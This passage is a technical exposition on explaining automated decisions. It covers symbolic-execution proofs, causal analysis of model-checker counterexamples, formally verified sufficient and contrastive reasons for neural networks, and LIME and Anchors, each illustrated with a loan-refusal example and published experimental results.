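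The weight the solver returns could be more revealing. If the tree's cut-off were a BMI of 30, a person 70 inches tall would have to weigh 147,000 pounds to reach it, and anyone who saw that number would suspect the units. An investigator could also ask whether any weight between 80 and 600 pounds leads to a high-risk result. If none does, the program ignores weight across the whole human range.

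No analysis of the tree alone can find this error. An analyst who ran the whole program on a few hundred realistic weights would also notice that weight never mattered, though the proof adds certainty that there are no exceptions. The advantage that Judson and colleagues claim over statistical methods, which they describe as examining only the model, therefore comes mostly from examining the whole program. Both the proof and the test runs depend on somebody knowing that the inputs were in pounds, because nothing in the code shows it.

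### What soid assumes

soid's proofs hold only if the program is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same inputs. The log must be faithful, and the code must be the version that made the decision. The proofs also assume that symbolic execution captured the program's paths exactly. If the engine missed a path, the solver could "prove" something false.

The tool's formulas describe the fixed-size numbers that computers use, including their rounding. It therefore avoids assuming unlimited whole numbers, a mistake that would have led to the faulty factorial program being certified.

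soid does not support deep neural networks, which many self-driving systems use. Judson and colleagues suggest that it could call on separate tools for verifying networks, and their 2024 description of the tool still lists this as future work. An investigator could meanwhile treat the network's output as an unknown input and analyse only the code around it. A "would" claim proved in this way is safe, because it holds whatever the network outputs. A counterexample is less reliable, because it may depend on an output that the network never produces.

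### Why a failed check is hard to read

soid answers questions about an event that has already happened. Before release, engineers more often want to know whether a system can ever violate a requirement. They can use a model checker, a tool that examines the possible runs of a model of the system. The engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The tool either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, which in this case is a run that begins at the starting state and ends in a violation.

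A counterexample proves that something is wrong without making clear what. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation*, reviewed 116 publications on the problem. Counterexamples are often long and cryptic, and many of the states and variables in them have nothing to do with the violation. They also show only a symptom of the fault, so the engineer has to search the model for it by hand.

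Of the publications reviewed, 54 present explanations as graphics, 35 as traces and 17 as text. The review found a lack of studies that tested the explanations with users.

### Which values caused the failure

One way to find the relevant values is to change them one at a time and see whether the failure disappears. This does not work when two faults are each enough to cause the failure, because correcting either one leaves the other. The analyst in the loan example had the same difficulty because no single change to the application reversed the refusal.

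Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causality solves the problem by allowing other values to change as well. In the version that Chockler uses, a set of values X caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a hypothetical change to some other values, called a contingency, under which changing X would remove the outcome. If X stays as it was, the outcome must persist under the contingency. It must also persist if only part of the contingency applies, or if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
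3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Chockler and Halpern added a measure called the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other values that must change before X becomes decisive. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before a given supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

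A small failure shows how this works on a run. Suppose the requirement is "whenever a request arrives, a grant follows at the next step", and the model checker returns this counterexample:

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Busy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The request at step 1 needs a grant at step 2, and the request at step 2 needs one at step 3, but neither grant arrives. Changing any one of the twelve values still leaves at least one request without its grant, so the one-at-a-time method finds no cause.

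The missing grant at step 2 is a cause of the failure, with a grant at step 3 as the contingency. Under that contingency alone, the requirement still fails because the first request has no grant. If a grant also arrives at step 2, the requirement holds. Since one other value had to change, the responsibility of the missing grant at step 2 is 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the missing grant at step 3 and to each of the two requests.

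The other eight values are not causes under any contingency. The busy signal does not appear in the requirement. The grant at step 1 answers no earlier request, and changing the requests at steps 3 and 4 or the grant at step 4 could never help satisfy the requirement. The engineer has four values to look at instead of twelve, and the reduction could be much larger in a run with hundreds of signals.

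But these four values explain only how the run violates the requirement. If the design withheld the grant at step 3 because the busy signal was on at step 2, the analysis will not show this, since it treats every value as independent. The analysis is fast because it uses only the run and the requirement, but the engineer has to go back to the design to find the fault.

IBM's RuleBase, a platform for verifying hardware, uses this approach and marks the causes as red dots on a diagram of the signals. Computing the exact causes would take too long for interactive use, so the tool makes a single pass over the run and marks an approximate set. Chockler reports that this set is correct on all but contrived examples. RuleBase therefore proves that the run violates the requirement, but not that the marked causes are correct.

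### Causes and the order of checks

The same definition gives another answer to the refused applicant's question about what mattered. If the only variables are the three inputs, the missed payment, the low income and the short time in the job are all causes, and each has responsibility 1/2. For instance, a higher income would have made the missed payment decisive.

That result ignores the order in which the program checked its conditions. Chockler discusses a well-known example with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the model contains only the two throws, both count as causes, but if it also records which rock hit first, Billy's throw no longer counts.

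When a program finds the missed payment and refuses without reading the income, the missed payment plays the same role as Suzy's rock. If the model includes a variable for whether the program reached the income check, only the missed payment remains a cause. This matches the notice that Regulation B seems to require. Symbolic execution shows whether the program reached the income check, because each row in its table of paths lists the conditions the program checked.

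### When a system does something unexpected

A system can meet all its requirements and still surprise its operator. For example, a wind park might order a turbine to keep running, but the turbine shuts down because of strong local wind. In *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026) use a solver to find which facts account for the difference between expected and perceived behaviour.

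Their method needs the park controller's model of the turbine and a model of how the turbine actually works. Each model lists the turbine's possible states and the inputs that move it from one state to another. The method also needs a list of assumptions, such as the command from the park, the wind speed and the charge in the turbine's battery. The solver then checks whether both models can end in the same state after k steps while all the assumptions hold.

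If they can't, the solver returns a group of conflicting constraints, called an unsatisfiable core. The algorithm removes the most heavily weighted of the turbine's assumptions in that group and tries again until the two models agree. The assumptions it removed are the explanation. In the example, it would report that the turbine would have followed the order if the wind had been weaker.

Alkhiyami and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of assumptions, but their algorithm does not guarantee one. For example, it may remove the battery charge, find that the models still disagree, and then remove the wind speed. The explanation will include the battery charge even if removing the wind speed alone would have made the models agree. The algorithm could correct this by restoring each removed assumption in turn and checking whether the models still agree, which takes one more solver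 call per assumption.

The explanation is also only as accurate as the two models. soid works from the code that ran, but these models are an engineer's description of the turbine, and the explanation will omit any fault the engineer left out.

### What engineers at Bosch understood

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, tested whether explanations of counterexamples help their intended users. They first surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, all with some knowledge of formal methods. Forty-four per cent found formal notation hard to understand, and 34 per cent found it easy. Even among the 11 who rated themselves experts, five found it hard and three found it easy. Nearly three quarters of all respondents found it hard to spot inconsistent specifications.

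Thirteen of the engineers then took part in an experiment. They first read a model checker's raw output for an airbag system whose requirements contradicted one another. The output was one long formula and a list of signal values over four states. They then watched a video about the researchers' explanation tool and read the tool's output for an electronic power steering system.

This second output named the two conflicting requirements in near-ordinary English, along with the components they belonged to. It also marked the state where the run went wrong and gave the value expected there. One of the two steering channels was passive when it should have been in control.

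| Number of engineers, out of 13, who | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (power steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they had understood the result | 6 | 12 |
| Identified all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the right reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed the right fix | 4 | 9 |

(The study reports reasons and fixes only for engineers who had identified at least some of the inconsistent specifications.)

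The engineers did better with the explanation on every measure, but the experiment had no control group. Everyone saw the raw output first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The engineers may also have wanted to be kind to a tool developed at their own company. But the design also worked against the explanation, because most participants found the steering system harder than the airbag, and the researchers had already highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output. The number of engineers who gave correct reasons rose from four to eleven, which probably reflects a real benefit, though thirteen people are too few to measure its size.

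The engineers were overconfident under both conditions. With the explanation, twelve thought they had understood the result, but only nine proposed the right fix. Two said the fault was hard to repair even with the explanation. An organisation that asks its staff only whether an explanation is clear will therefore overestimate how well they understand it.

Of the nine who gave an opinion on using the tool in their own projects, only four were in favour. Most of those against said it did not fit their existing tools and processes.

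### Letting AI write the specification and the proof

Most of the human effort in these methods comes before the solver starts. One verification expert in the Bosch survey recalled a project in which formalising the system and its requirements took a couple of hours and checking them took a few seconds. A systems engineer said few people at the company wanted to do the formalising. Even with the Bosch tool, an engineer has to translate the written requirements by hand before the automatic steps can begin.

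Language models can now write both specifications and proofs, which reduces this labour, but relying on them is safer for proofs. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and a model can make many. Nothing comparable can check whether a specification matches what people intended, so the main risk becomes the subtly wrong specification that *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* warns about.

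Human experts run the same risk. The soid query about a range of positions was broader than the English question about a car that arrived first. If a language model had written the query, a lawyer who saw only the question and the answer could not have noticed the difference.

Much of the work therefore moves from writing formulas to reviewing them. The review can be quick for a question about a single accident, because the formula describes a few inputs and one behaviour, but it takes far longer for a specification that covers everything a car should do. In both cases, the solver can help by producing a few concrete scenarios that fit the formula. A lawyer who cannot read temporal logic can still look at a picture of two cars at an intersection and say whether the question was about that situation.

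## Proving which inputs fixed a learned model's output

An engineer can list the paths through a lending program because a programmer wrote its conditions. If the lender uses a neural network trained on old loan files, every applicant's details go through the same series of sums, and no line of code refuses people with missed payments. But a trained network is an exact function. An engineer who has its weights, the numbers set during training, can write it as a logical formula and use a solver to find which of the applicant's details were enough to guarantee the refusal.

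### Two kinds of reason

For a model f and an applicant v, a sufficient reason is a minimal set S of inputs that settles the output when fixed (∀x: if x equals v on S, then f(x) = f(v)). A contrastive reason is a minimal set S of inputs that can be changed to alter the output (∃x: x equals v outside S, and f(x) ≠ f(v)). In both cases, "minimal" means that no smaller set contained in S has the same property. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats sufficient reasons as answers to "Why?" and contrastive reasons as answers to "Why not?". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that "abductive explanation", "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" mean the same thing.

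A sufficient reason guarantees the predicted class, but the model's confidence may still vary with the other inputs. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) makes this point about boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees.

The definition also holds each input at its exact value. If a model takes income as a number, a reason might be "an income of exactly 31,000 and exactly two years in the job". The applicant cannot infer from this what the model would output for an income of 32,000. Marques-Silva describes "inflated" explanations that replace single values with ranges, such as "any income up to 40,000". These are more useful to an applicant, and computing one has no higher computational complexity.

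### Freeing one input at a time

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives a simple procedure for finding a sufficient reason for the output of any model that can be written as constraints. The procedure starts with every input fixed at its actual value. It then frees each input in turn, letting it take any value, and uses a solver to check whether the output can change. If the output can change, the procedure fixes the input again; otherwise it leaves the input free. The inputs still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

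In the loan example, the software approves if B and (A or C), where A is a high enough income, B a clean payment record and C a long enough time in the job. The refused applicant fails all three. Two orders of freeing the inputs give two different results:

| Order | First input | Second input | Third input | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Free A: always refused, so A stays free | Free B: approval possible if A and B hold, so fix B | Free C: always refused, so C stays free | {B fails} |
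| B, A, C | Free B: always refused, so B stays free | Free A: approval possible if A and B hold, so fix A | Free C: approval possible if B and C hold, so fix C | {A fails, C fails} |

Each input needs only one test. Once the solver has found a way to approve the applicant with B free, freeing more inputs later can't remove that possibility, so B must stay fixed. A model with 14 inputs therefore takes 14 solver calls.

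Any order that starts with B gives the second reason, and all the others give the first. The order comes from the engineer's analysis, so it is not evidence of how the model reached its output. For ordinary code, the path the program took can show which of two true reasons a notice under Regulation B should cite. A neural network reads every input every time, so it has no such path to examine. A lender could therefore choose the order that gives the less awkward reason and still have a valid proof. Requiring the lender to fix the order in advance, or to compute every reason when there are only a few, would make this harder.

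### How each kind determines the other

The applicant's contrastive reasons are {A, B} (a higher income and a clean record) and {B, C} (a clean record and a longer time in the job). An engineer can derive these from the sufficient reasons without querying the solver again.

A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of each. It is minimal if it has no member to spare. For the loan example:

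- The sufficient reasons are {B} and {A, C}. Their minimal hitting sets are {A, B} and {B, C}, which are the contrastive reasons.
- The contrastive reasons are {A, B} and {B, C}. Their minimal hitting sets are {B} and {A, C}, which are the sufficient reasons.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that this always holds, using a result about fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s. A set of inputs S settles the output exactly when no change to the inputs outside S can alter the output. No contrastive reason can therefore lie wholly outside S, so S must contain at least one input from each contrastive reason.

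An input therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive reason. An input that belongs to neither is irrelevant to the decision, and researchers use this to test scores such as SHAP.

The same relationship helps to find the smallest sufficient reason, which the deletion procedure may miss. (It can return {A fails, C fails}, which has no input to spare but is larger than {B fails}.) Ignatiev and colleagues gave the method in 2019. For the refused applicant, it could go like this:

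1. The engineer proposes the empty set. The solver returns an approved applicant who differs in A and B, so any sufficient reason must include A or B.
2. The engineer proposes {A}. The solver returns an approved applicant who differs in B and C, so any sufficient reason must also include B or C.
3. The smallest set that meets both demands is {B}. The solver finds no approved applicant with a missed payment, so {B} is a smallest sufficient reason.

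With three inputs this takes three solver calls, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Which models are cheap to explain

For some models, the engineer can answer each question in the deletion procedure without a solver. In a decision tree, the engineer only needs to check the paths that end in a different output. If each of those paths conflicts with at least one fixed value, the output can't change.

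Monotone models are even easier to check. In a monotone credit model, improving an input never makes the result worse. To find out whether a refusal could change, the engineer sets every free input to its most favourable value and runs the model once. If the result is still a refusal, no other values would have helped. The loan rule is monotone, so three ordinary runs would have been enough for each row of the table above.

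Marques-Silva lists both families, along with naive Bayes classifiers and some kinds of logical circuit, among those for which finding one reason takes polynomial time. This means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which is an argument for choosing such a model if it is accurate enough.

This analysis is useful even for decision trees, although people often call them self-explanatory. Suppose a tree tests income first and then the payment record, and refuses anyone who missed a payment. One refused applicant's path reads "low income, missed payment, refuse", but the missed payment was enough by itself. Marques-Silva reports that tree paths can contain arbitrarily many such unnecessary inputs.

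Sufficient reasons are much harder to prove for neural networks. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), verifying a network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Here a solution is a counterexample, which the engineer can check by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Proving that a reason is sufficient means proving that no counterexample exists, which is the corresponding coNP-complete problem.

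Finding a smallest reason is harder still in general. Ignatiev and colleagues place it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. It involves two nested questions, whether there is a set of at most k inputs to fix and whether fixing them keeps the output the same for all values of the other inputs.

Explaining decision lists, random forests and boosted trees is also computationally hard in the worst case, but Marques-Silva reports that solvers can compute explanations for many such models efficiently in practice. A credit model built from trees, with a few dozen inputs, may therefore be feasible to explain.

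All of this assumes a fixed list of inputs, for which a sufficient reason always exists. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that one may not exist for graphs and strings when an explanation is a part of the structure. Suppose a model flags any list of transactions whose length is even. Every part of a flagged list, including the whole list, also appears inside some longer list of odd length. So no part of the list guarantees the flag, although the rule is simple.

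### The first neural networks

In their 2019 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues translated small networks into constraints. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called ReLU. For weights w, inputs x and a constant b, the translation is

y − s = w·x + b, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and y or s equal to zero

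where y is the neuron's output. Every neuron adds a choice between two cases, and this is where the difficulty comes from, because the number of combinations can double with each neuron.

The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons and between 9 and 32 inputs. The better of two kinds of solver usually found a sufficient reason in under a second. On a dataset of Australian credit applications with 14 inputs, it took a third of a second on average. The reasons for that dataset contained 1 to 14 inputs, with an average of 8.8. This average is more than twice the four reasons that the comments to Regulation B treat as a useful maximum.

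On the nine datasets where the researchers could compute both, the deletion procedure's reasons were larger than the smallest possible ones by an average of 0.1 to 2 inputs, depending on the dataset. For records of votes in the US Congress, for instance, the deletion procedure's reasons averaged 4.6 inputs and the smallest possible ones averaged 3.5. On the other three datasets, including the credit applications, the search for the smallest reasons did not finish within half an hour.

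Sufficient reasons were harder to compute for images. For networks that told two handwritten digits apart, with 784 pixels as inputs, finding one sufficient reason took 53 seconds on average, and the reason contained about 64 per cent of the pixels. The researchers found no smallest reason within an hour. The order in which the procedure freed pixels also affected the result here. When it started from the top left corner, it kept the bottom of the image, which was correct but did not show why the image looked like a 1 or a 3.

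### Limiting how far inputs may change

Later work on images usually lets each free pixel change only a little. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call a set of inputs a verified explanation if the output stays the same whenever the other inputs move by at most ε. In a common version, where the limit applies to each input separately, this is:

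∀x: if x equals v on S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every other input i, then f(x) = f(v)

Neural network verifiers can check whether certain inputs fixed a network's output, because this is almost the same as checking whether small disturbances can fool the network. Many verifiers follow ranges of values through the layers. In a toy example from Bassan and colleagues, a network has three inputs with values 0, 1 and 1. An engineer fixes the last two and lets the first vary between 0 and 1. A neuron that adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third then receives a value between 3 and 5. By the last layer, one class scores between 15 and 22 and the other between 46 and 55, so the second class wins for every value of the first input in that range.

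If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the ranges may include values the network can never produce. An exact verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as a given neuron being on or off, and checks each one. A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown".

Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX+, speeds up the deletion procedure. It uses ranges to estimate how much each pixel matters, then tries to free the least important ones first, which leads to smaller explanations. It also tests pixels in batches. If one call shows that the output can't change when half the remaining pixels are free, the system frees that half at once; otherwise, it splits the batch and tries again. Batching takes more calls than testing pixels one by one when nearly all of them belong in the explanation, but most images have large irrelevant areas. Compared with its predecessor, VeriX+ cut explanation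 size by 38 per cent on a set of traffic signs (GTSRB) and time by 90 per cent on handwritten digits (MNIST).

### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each call by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller, "abstract" network. This network's output is a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set of pixels that guarantees the abstract network's decision also guarantees the original's. A set that guarantees the original's decision may not guarantee the abstract network's, because the range may be too wide. When the abstract network can't establish whether a pixel can vary without changing the decision, the algorithm restores some of the merged neurons and checks again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 per cent at a time.

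This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, and from about 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On GTSRB the average fell from six and a half hours to just under three. The MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network had about 4.2 million weights.

Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors, a faster post-hoc method that uses sampling to look for nearly sufficient sets of inputs. Only 25 per cent of its explanations on MNIST, 17 per cent on GTSRB and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 were sufficient within the same limits. Anchors took about a second or less per explanation, much less time than a proof, but its explanations were usually wrong if read as claims that the chosen inputs always fix the output.

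The chosen limit strongly affects how much a proof guarantees. On MNIST, explanations averaged 59 pixels when each free pixel could change by up to 0.007, and 219 when it could change by up to 0.012. A short explanation may therefore reflect only a weak guarantee. The limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of about 0.004, so a proof with a limit of 0.001 would cover no other image that such a file could hold.

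### Freeing many pixels at once

The solver calls still run one after another, because testing inputs separately and then freeing them together is unsafe. In the loan example, freeing either A or B alone can't change the refusal, but freeing both can.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) get around this by computing, for each rival class, how far it trails the winning class and the most that freeing each pixel could add to its score. They may free a group of pixels if the total added stays within the gap for every rival. In their example, two rivals trail by 10 and 20, and three pixels could add at most 2 and 8, 7 and 4, and 3 and 3 to their scores. Freeing the first and third pixels adds at most 5 and 11, which is safe. Freeing the second as well would bring the first rival's total to 12, which exceeds its gap of 10, so that pixel stays fixed.

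Their system, FAME, repeats this step. It limits how many more pixels may change at once, which makes the ranges tighter and often lets it free further pixels. The result is always sufficient, but since it relies on ranges, it may keep pixels that an exact verifier would free. FAME can therefore pass its result to VeriX+ for a final check. The researchers compared the average number of inputs kept and the time per image on four networks:

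| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 inputs, 14 s | 225 inputs, 9 s | 224 inputs, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 inputs, 57 s | 122 inputs, 6 s | 114 inputs, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 inputs, 56 s | 333 inputs, 5 s | 333 inputs, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 inputs, 185 s | 322 inputs, 7 s | 322 inputs, 138 s |

FAME was faster on every network. Its explanations were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that it consistently gives smaller ones. All four networks are tiny; the fully connected ones have 20 hidden neurons, and the larger convolutional one has about 1,100. The averages leave out images on which no allowed change could alter the output, since those need no fixed pixels.

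The final check removed the unnecessary inputs it could find in FAME's explanations, an average of 9 on the convolutional MNIST network and fewer than one on the others. Before that check, the researchers could guarantee only that no more than 104 inputs on the convolutional MNIST network and 220 on the convolutional GTSRB network were unnecessary. The final figures depend on the verifier, because VeriX+ keeps an input whenever the verifier returns "unknown". Nobody computed the smallest possible explanations for these networks, so the gap between those and the final explanations is unknown.

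FAME also produced the first explanations of its abstract kind for a ResNet, a type of network with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report a lower average of 241 for the complete procedure, and don't explain why it frees fewer pixels when its final step should only free more. The explanation still contains between about half and three quarters of the image, depending on the figure used, so a person would learn little from it.

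### When the verifier runs out of time

The deletion procedure keeps an input if the verifier finds a counterexample or can't resolve the question. Only a counterexample shows that the input mattered, but a reader can't tell which inputs were kept for that reason. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) therefore sorts inputs into three groups: those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not resolve.

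Researchers tried this on a digit-recognition network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. The ordinary explanation of one image covered a large part of it, mostly because the verifier timed out. Only a few pixels had actual counterexamples, and these traced a recognisable change from one digit to another. Reporting those pixels separately seems the most honest format for large networks, since it distinguishes what the verifier showed from what it failed to show. However, the network came from research on training models to be easy to certify, so an ordinary network of the same size could be much harder to verify.

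Verifiers have improved quickly. Bassan said in a 2025 talk, *Formal XAI*, that they could handle fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023 to 2025, but still could not handle state-of-the-art models. Explaining one decision also takes many verifier calls, so explanations lag behind verification. The largest language models have a trillion weights or more, over 200,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network that Bassan and colleagues explained.

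Language models pose another obstacle besides their size. A sufficient reason guarantees that the output stays the same, so for a model that writes paragraphs, someone would first have to define which paragraphs count as the same. Bassan and colleagues explained a small classifier of medical safety texts in under a second, but they varied the numbers that represent a sentence inside the model rather than the sentence's words.

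### Proofs about impossible applicants

A common objection to all these methods is that their proofs cover inputs that could never occur. For example, the solver may include a rejected applicant's age in the explanation only because the model would have approved a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The explanation is then longer than necessary, and the applicant may conclude that age matters.

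Marques-Silva describes one reply, which is to infer constraints on the inputs and search only among cases that satisfy them. Suppose again that nobody with a low income in the lender's town has been in a job for more than three years. If the engineer adds this as a constraint, a low income alone becomes a sufficient reason for the refusal, because it implies a short time in the job. {B, C} is no longer a contrastive reason, because changing those inputs would combine a low income with a long time in the job, which the constraint rules out.

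Using this constraint shortens the explanation but changes what it proves. The software would still approve somebody with a low income, a clean record and ten years in a job. "A low income always leads to refusal" is therefore true only while nobody like that lives in the town. An engineer who gives such a reason should state the constraint with it.

Constraints can exclude impossible combinations but not unlikely ones. If most people with low incomes also have short job histories, a proof that treats every combination alike ignores the correlation. A probabilistic reason takes it into account by requiring only that

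P(f(x) = f(v), given that x equals v on S) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ. If all eight kinds of applicant in the loan example are equally common, the software refuses 75 per cent of those with a low income and 62.5 per cent of applicants overall. At a threshold of 70 per cent, the low income is a reason by itself, and so is the short time in the job. At 80 per cent, neither is. The answer depends on the threshold and on how common each kind of applicant is, so somebody has to justify both.

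A probabilistic reason is a formal explanation if the engineer computes the probability exactly from the model and a stated distribution, and a post-hoc explanation if the engineer estimates it by sampling. For probabilistic reasons, a single pass of the deletion procedure is no longer guaranteed to remove every unnecessary input, because fixing one more input can sometimes lower the probability.

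Limiting how far inputs can move from their original values also stops the solver from considering absurd cases. This suits images better than loans, because a missed payment is either on file or not and can't change by 0.01. If the engineer lets the refused applicant's income vary by 5 per cent and holds the other inputs fixed, no allowed change reverses the refusal, so the sufficient reason is the empty set. Under such a limit, explanations of clear-cut decisions contain fewer inputs than explanations of borderline ones.

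### Explanations too long to read

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) argues that sufficient reasons often contain more inputs than people can take in. The experiments support this, since the reasons contained nearly nine of the 14 inputs for the credit applications and more than a hundred pixels for a single digit. The paper instead proposes a linear formula with few terms, fitted around the case and backed by a probabilistic guarantee. The formula is shorter, but unlike a sufficient reason, it can have exceptions.

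Images pose another problem because a pixel means nothing by itself. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) computes explanations made of named concepts instead. It tests whether a concept matters by erasing it and checking whether the output changes. An explanation such as "the wheels were enough" is much easier to understand than a list of 200 pixels, but it is only as reliable as the erasing step, which might remove more than the wheels or leave traces of them.

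A sufficient reason rules out every other output, even harmless ones, so it also helps to ask a narrower question. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that lets the user name one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. ViTaX ranks pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that mistake, then proves that small changes to a group of the highest-ranked pixels can't cause it. It finds the group's size by binary search, which takes about ten verifier calls for a thousand pixels.

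The guarantee covers only changes to the chosen pixels, so the network could still make the same mistake if other pixels change. It is closer to a safety check against one particular misclassification than to an explanation of why the network recognised a stop sign.

### Choosing among true reasons

The two reasons for the loan refusal are easy to list, but the number of reasons can grow very quickly. Suppose a model refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 warning signs, and an applicant has all 20. Any 10 of them are a sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 reasons, all true and all the same size. Listing them would be pointless, although the rule can be stated in one sentence.

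Real networks can also have many reasons for one output. *VeriX* (2022) explained each of ten handwritten digits 100 times, freeing the pixels in a new random order each time, and the explanations of the same digit varied in size. Starting with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive almost always gave a smaller explanation than a random order did. That is a sensible default, but a smaller explanation is not always more useful to an applicant.

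Hitting sets are a partial remedy because algorithms can use them to list reasons of both kinds one at a time and stop when they have enough. The engineer can then look for inputs that appear in every reason of one kind. The missed payment is in both contrastive reasons for the loan refusal, so if the applicant is told about only one input, it should probably be the missed payment.

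## Producing a post-hoc explanation of a learned model

LIME, Anchors, counterfactual search and SHAP need little more than the ability to run a model, so a lender can use them even when its credit model is too large for a solver to analyse. The analyst changes details of an application, runs the model on the altered versions and condenses the outputs into an explanation short enough for a letter.

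*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares post-hoc explanations with statistics such as the average. An average can be correct and still mislead someone who doesn't know which question it answers. In their view, counterfactuals and Anchors answer clear questions. LIME and SHAP are both meant to measure which inputs were important, but methods of this kind often give very different results for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

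The loan example shows where the differences come from. The software approves an applicant who has a clean payment record (B) and either a high income (A) or a long time in the job (C). The refused applicant fails all three conditions, and the analyst sees only the model's outputs.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case:

1. The analyst generates many altered versions of the application by changing details at random.
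2. The model gives its output for each version.
3. The analyst gives more weight to versions that resemble the original.
4. A regression finds the linear formula that best fits the weighted outputs, and the analyst reports its largest coefficients.

The analyst must decide how fast the weight falls as an application becomes less like the original. Suppose the altered versions cover all eight combinations of A, B and C equally often, and an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The coefficients are then:

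| Each changed detail divides the weight by | Clean record | High income | Long time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all versions count equally) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the last row, nearly all the weight is on the original application and the three versions with a single change, and the model refuses all four. Depending on the weights, the applicant could be told that the payment record mattered a great deal or that nothing did. The two settings describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, so neither is a mistake.

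The formula also only approximates the model. With equal weights, it gives the refused applicant a value of −0.25, although the model outputs 0. A LIME explanation therefore shows only that these coefficients fit these runs best under these weights, and the analyst should report how well they fit.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine a rejected loan applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If a larger request should not have helped, the model's estimates are wrong for some applications similar to hers. They may still be right for her own, so the explanation gives her reason for suspicion but not enough to overturn the refusal.

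### Anchors

Anchors searches for a short rule, made of the applicant's own details, under which the model's output nearly always stays the same. It builds the rule one detail at a time. To test each candidate, it generates random applications that match the rule and measures the proportion that receive the same output, called the rule's precision. The search stops when the precision is very likely above a threshold, often 95 per cent, and gives priority to rules that apply to more people.

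If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, these are the candidates for the refusal:

| Rule | Precision | Share of applicants it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 75% | 50% |
| Missed payment | 100% | 50% |
| Low income and short time in the job | 100% | 25% |

Anchors would report the missed payment. It would very probably report the same rule if the software also contained the forgotten branch that approves the lender's own staff, because so few random applications reach that branch. At least 95 per cent of applicants who match the rule would still be refused, but not all of them.

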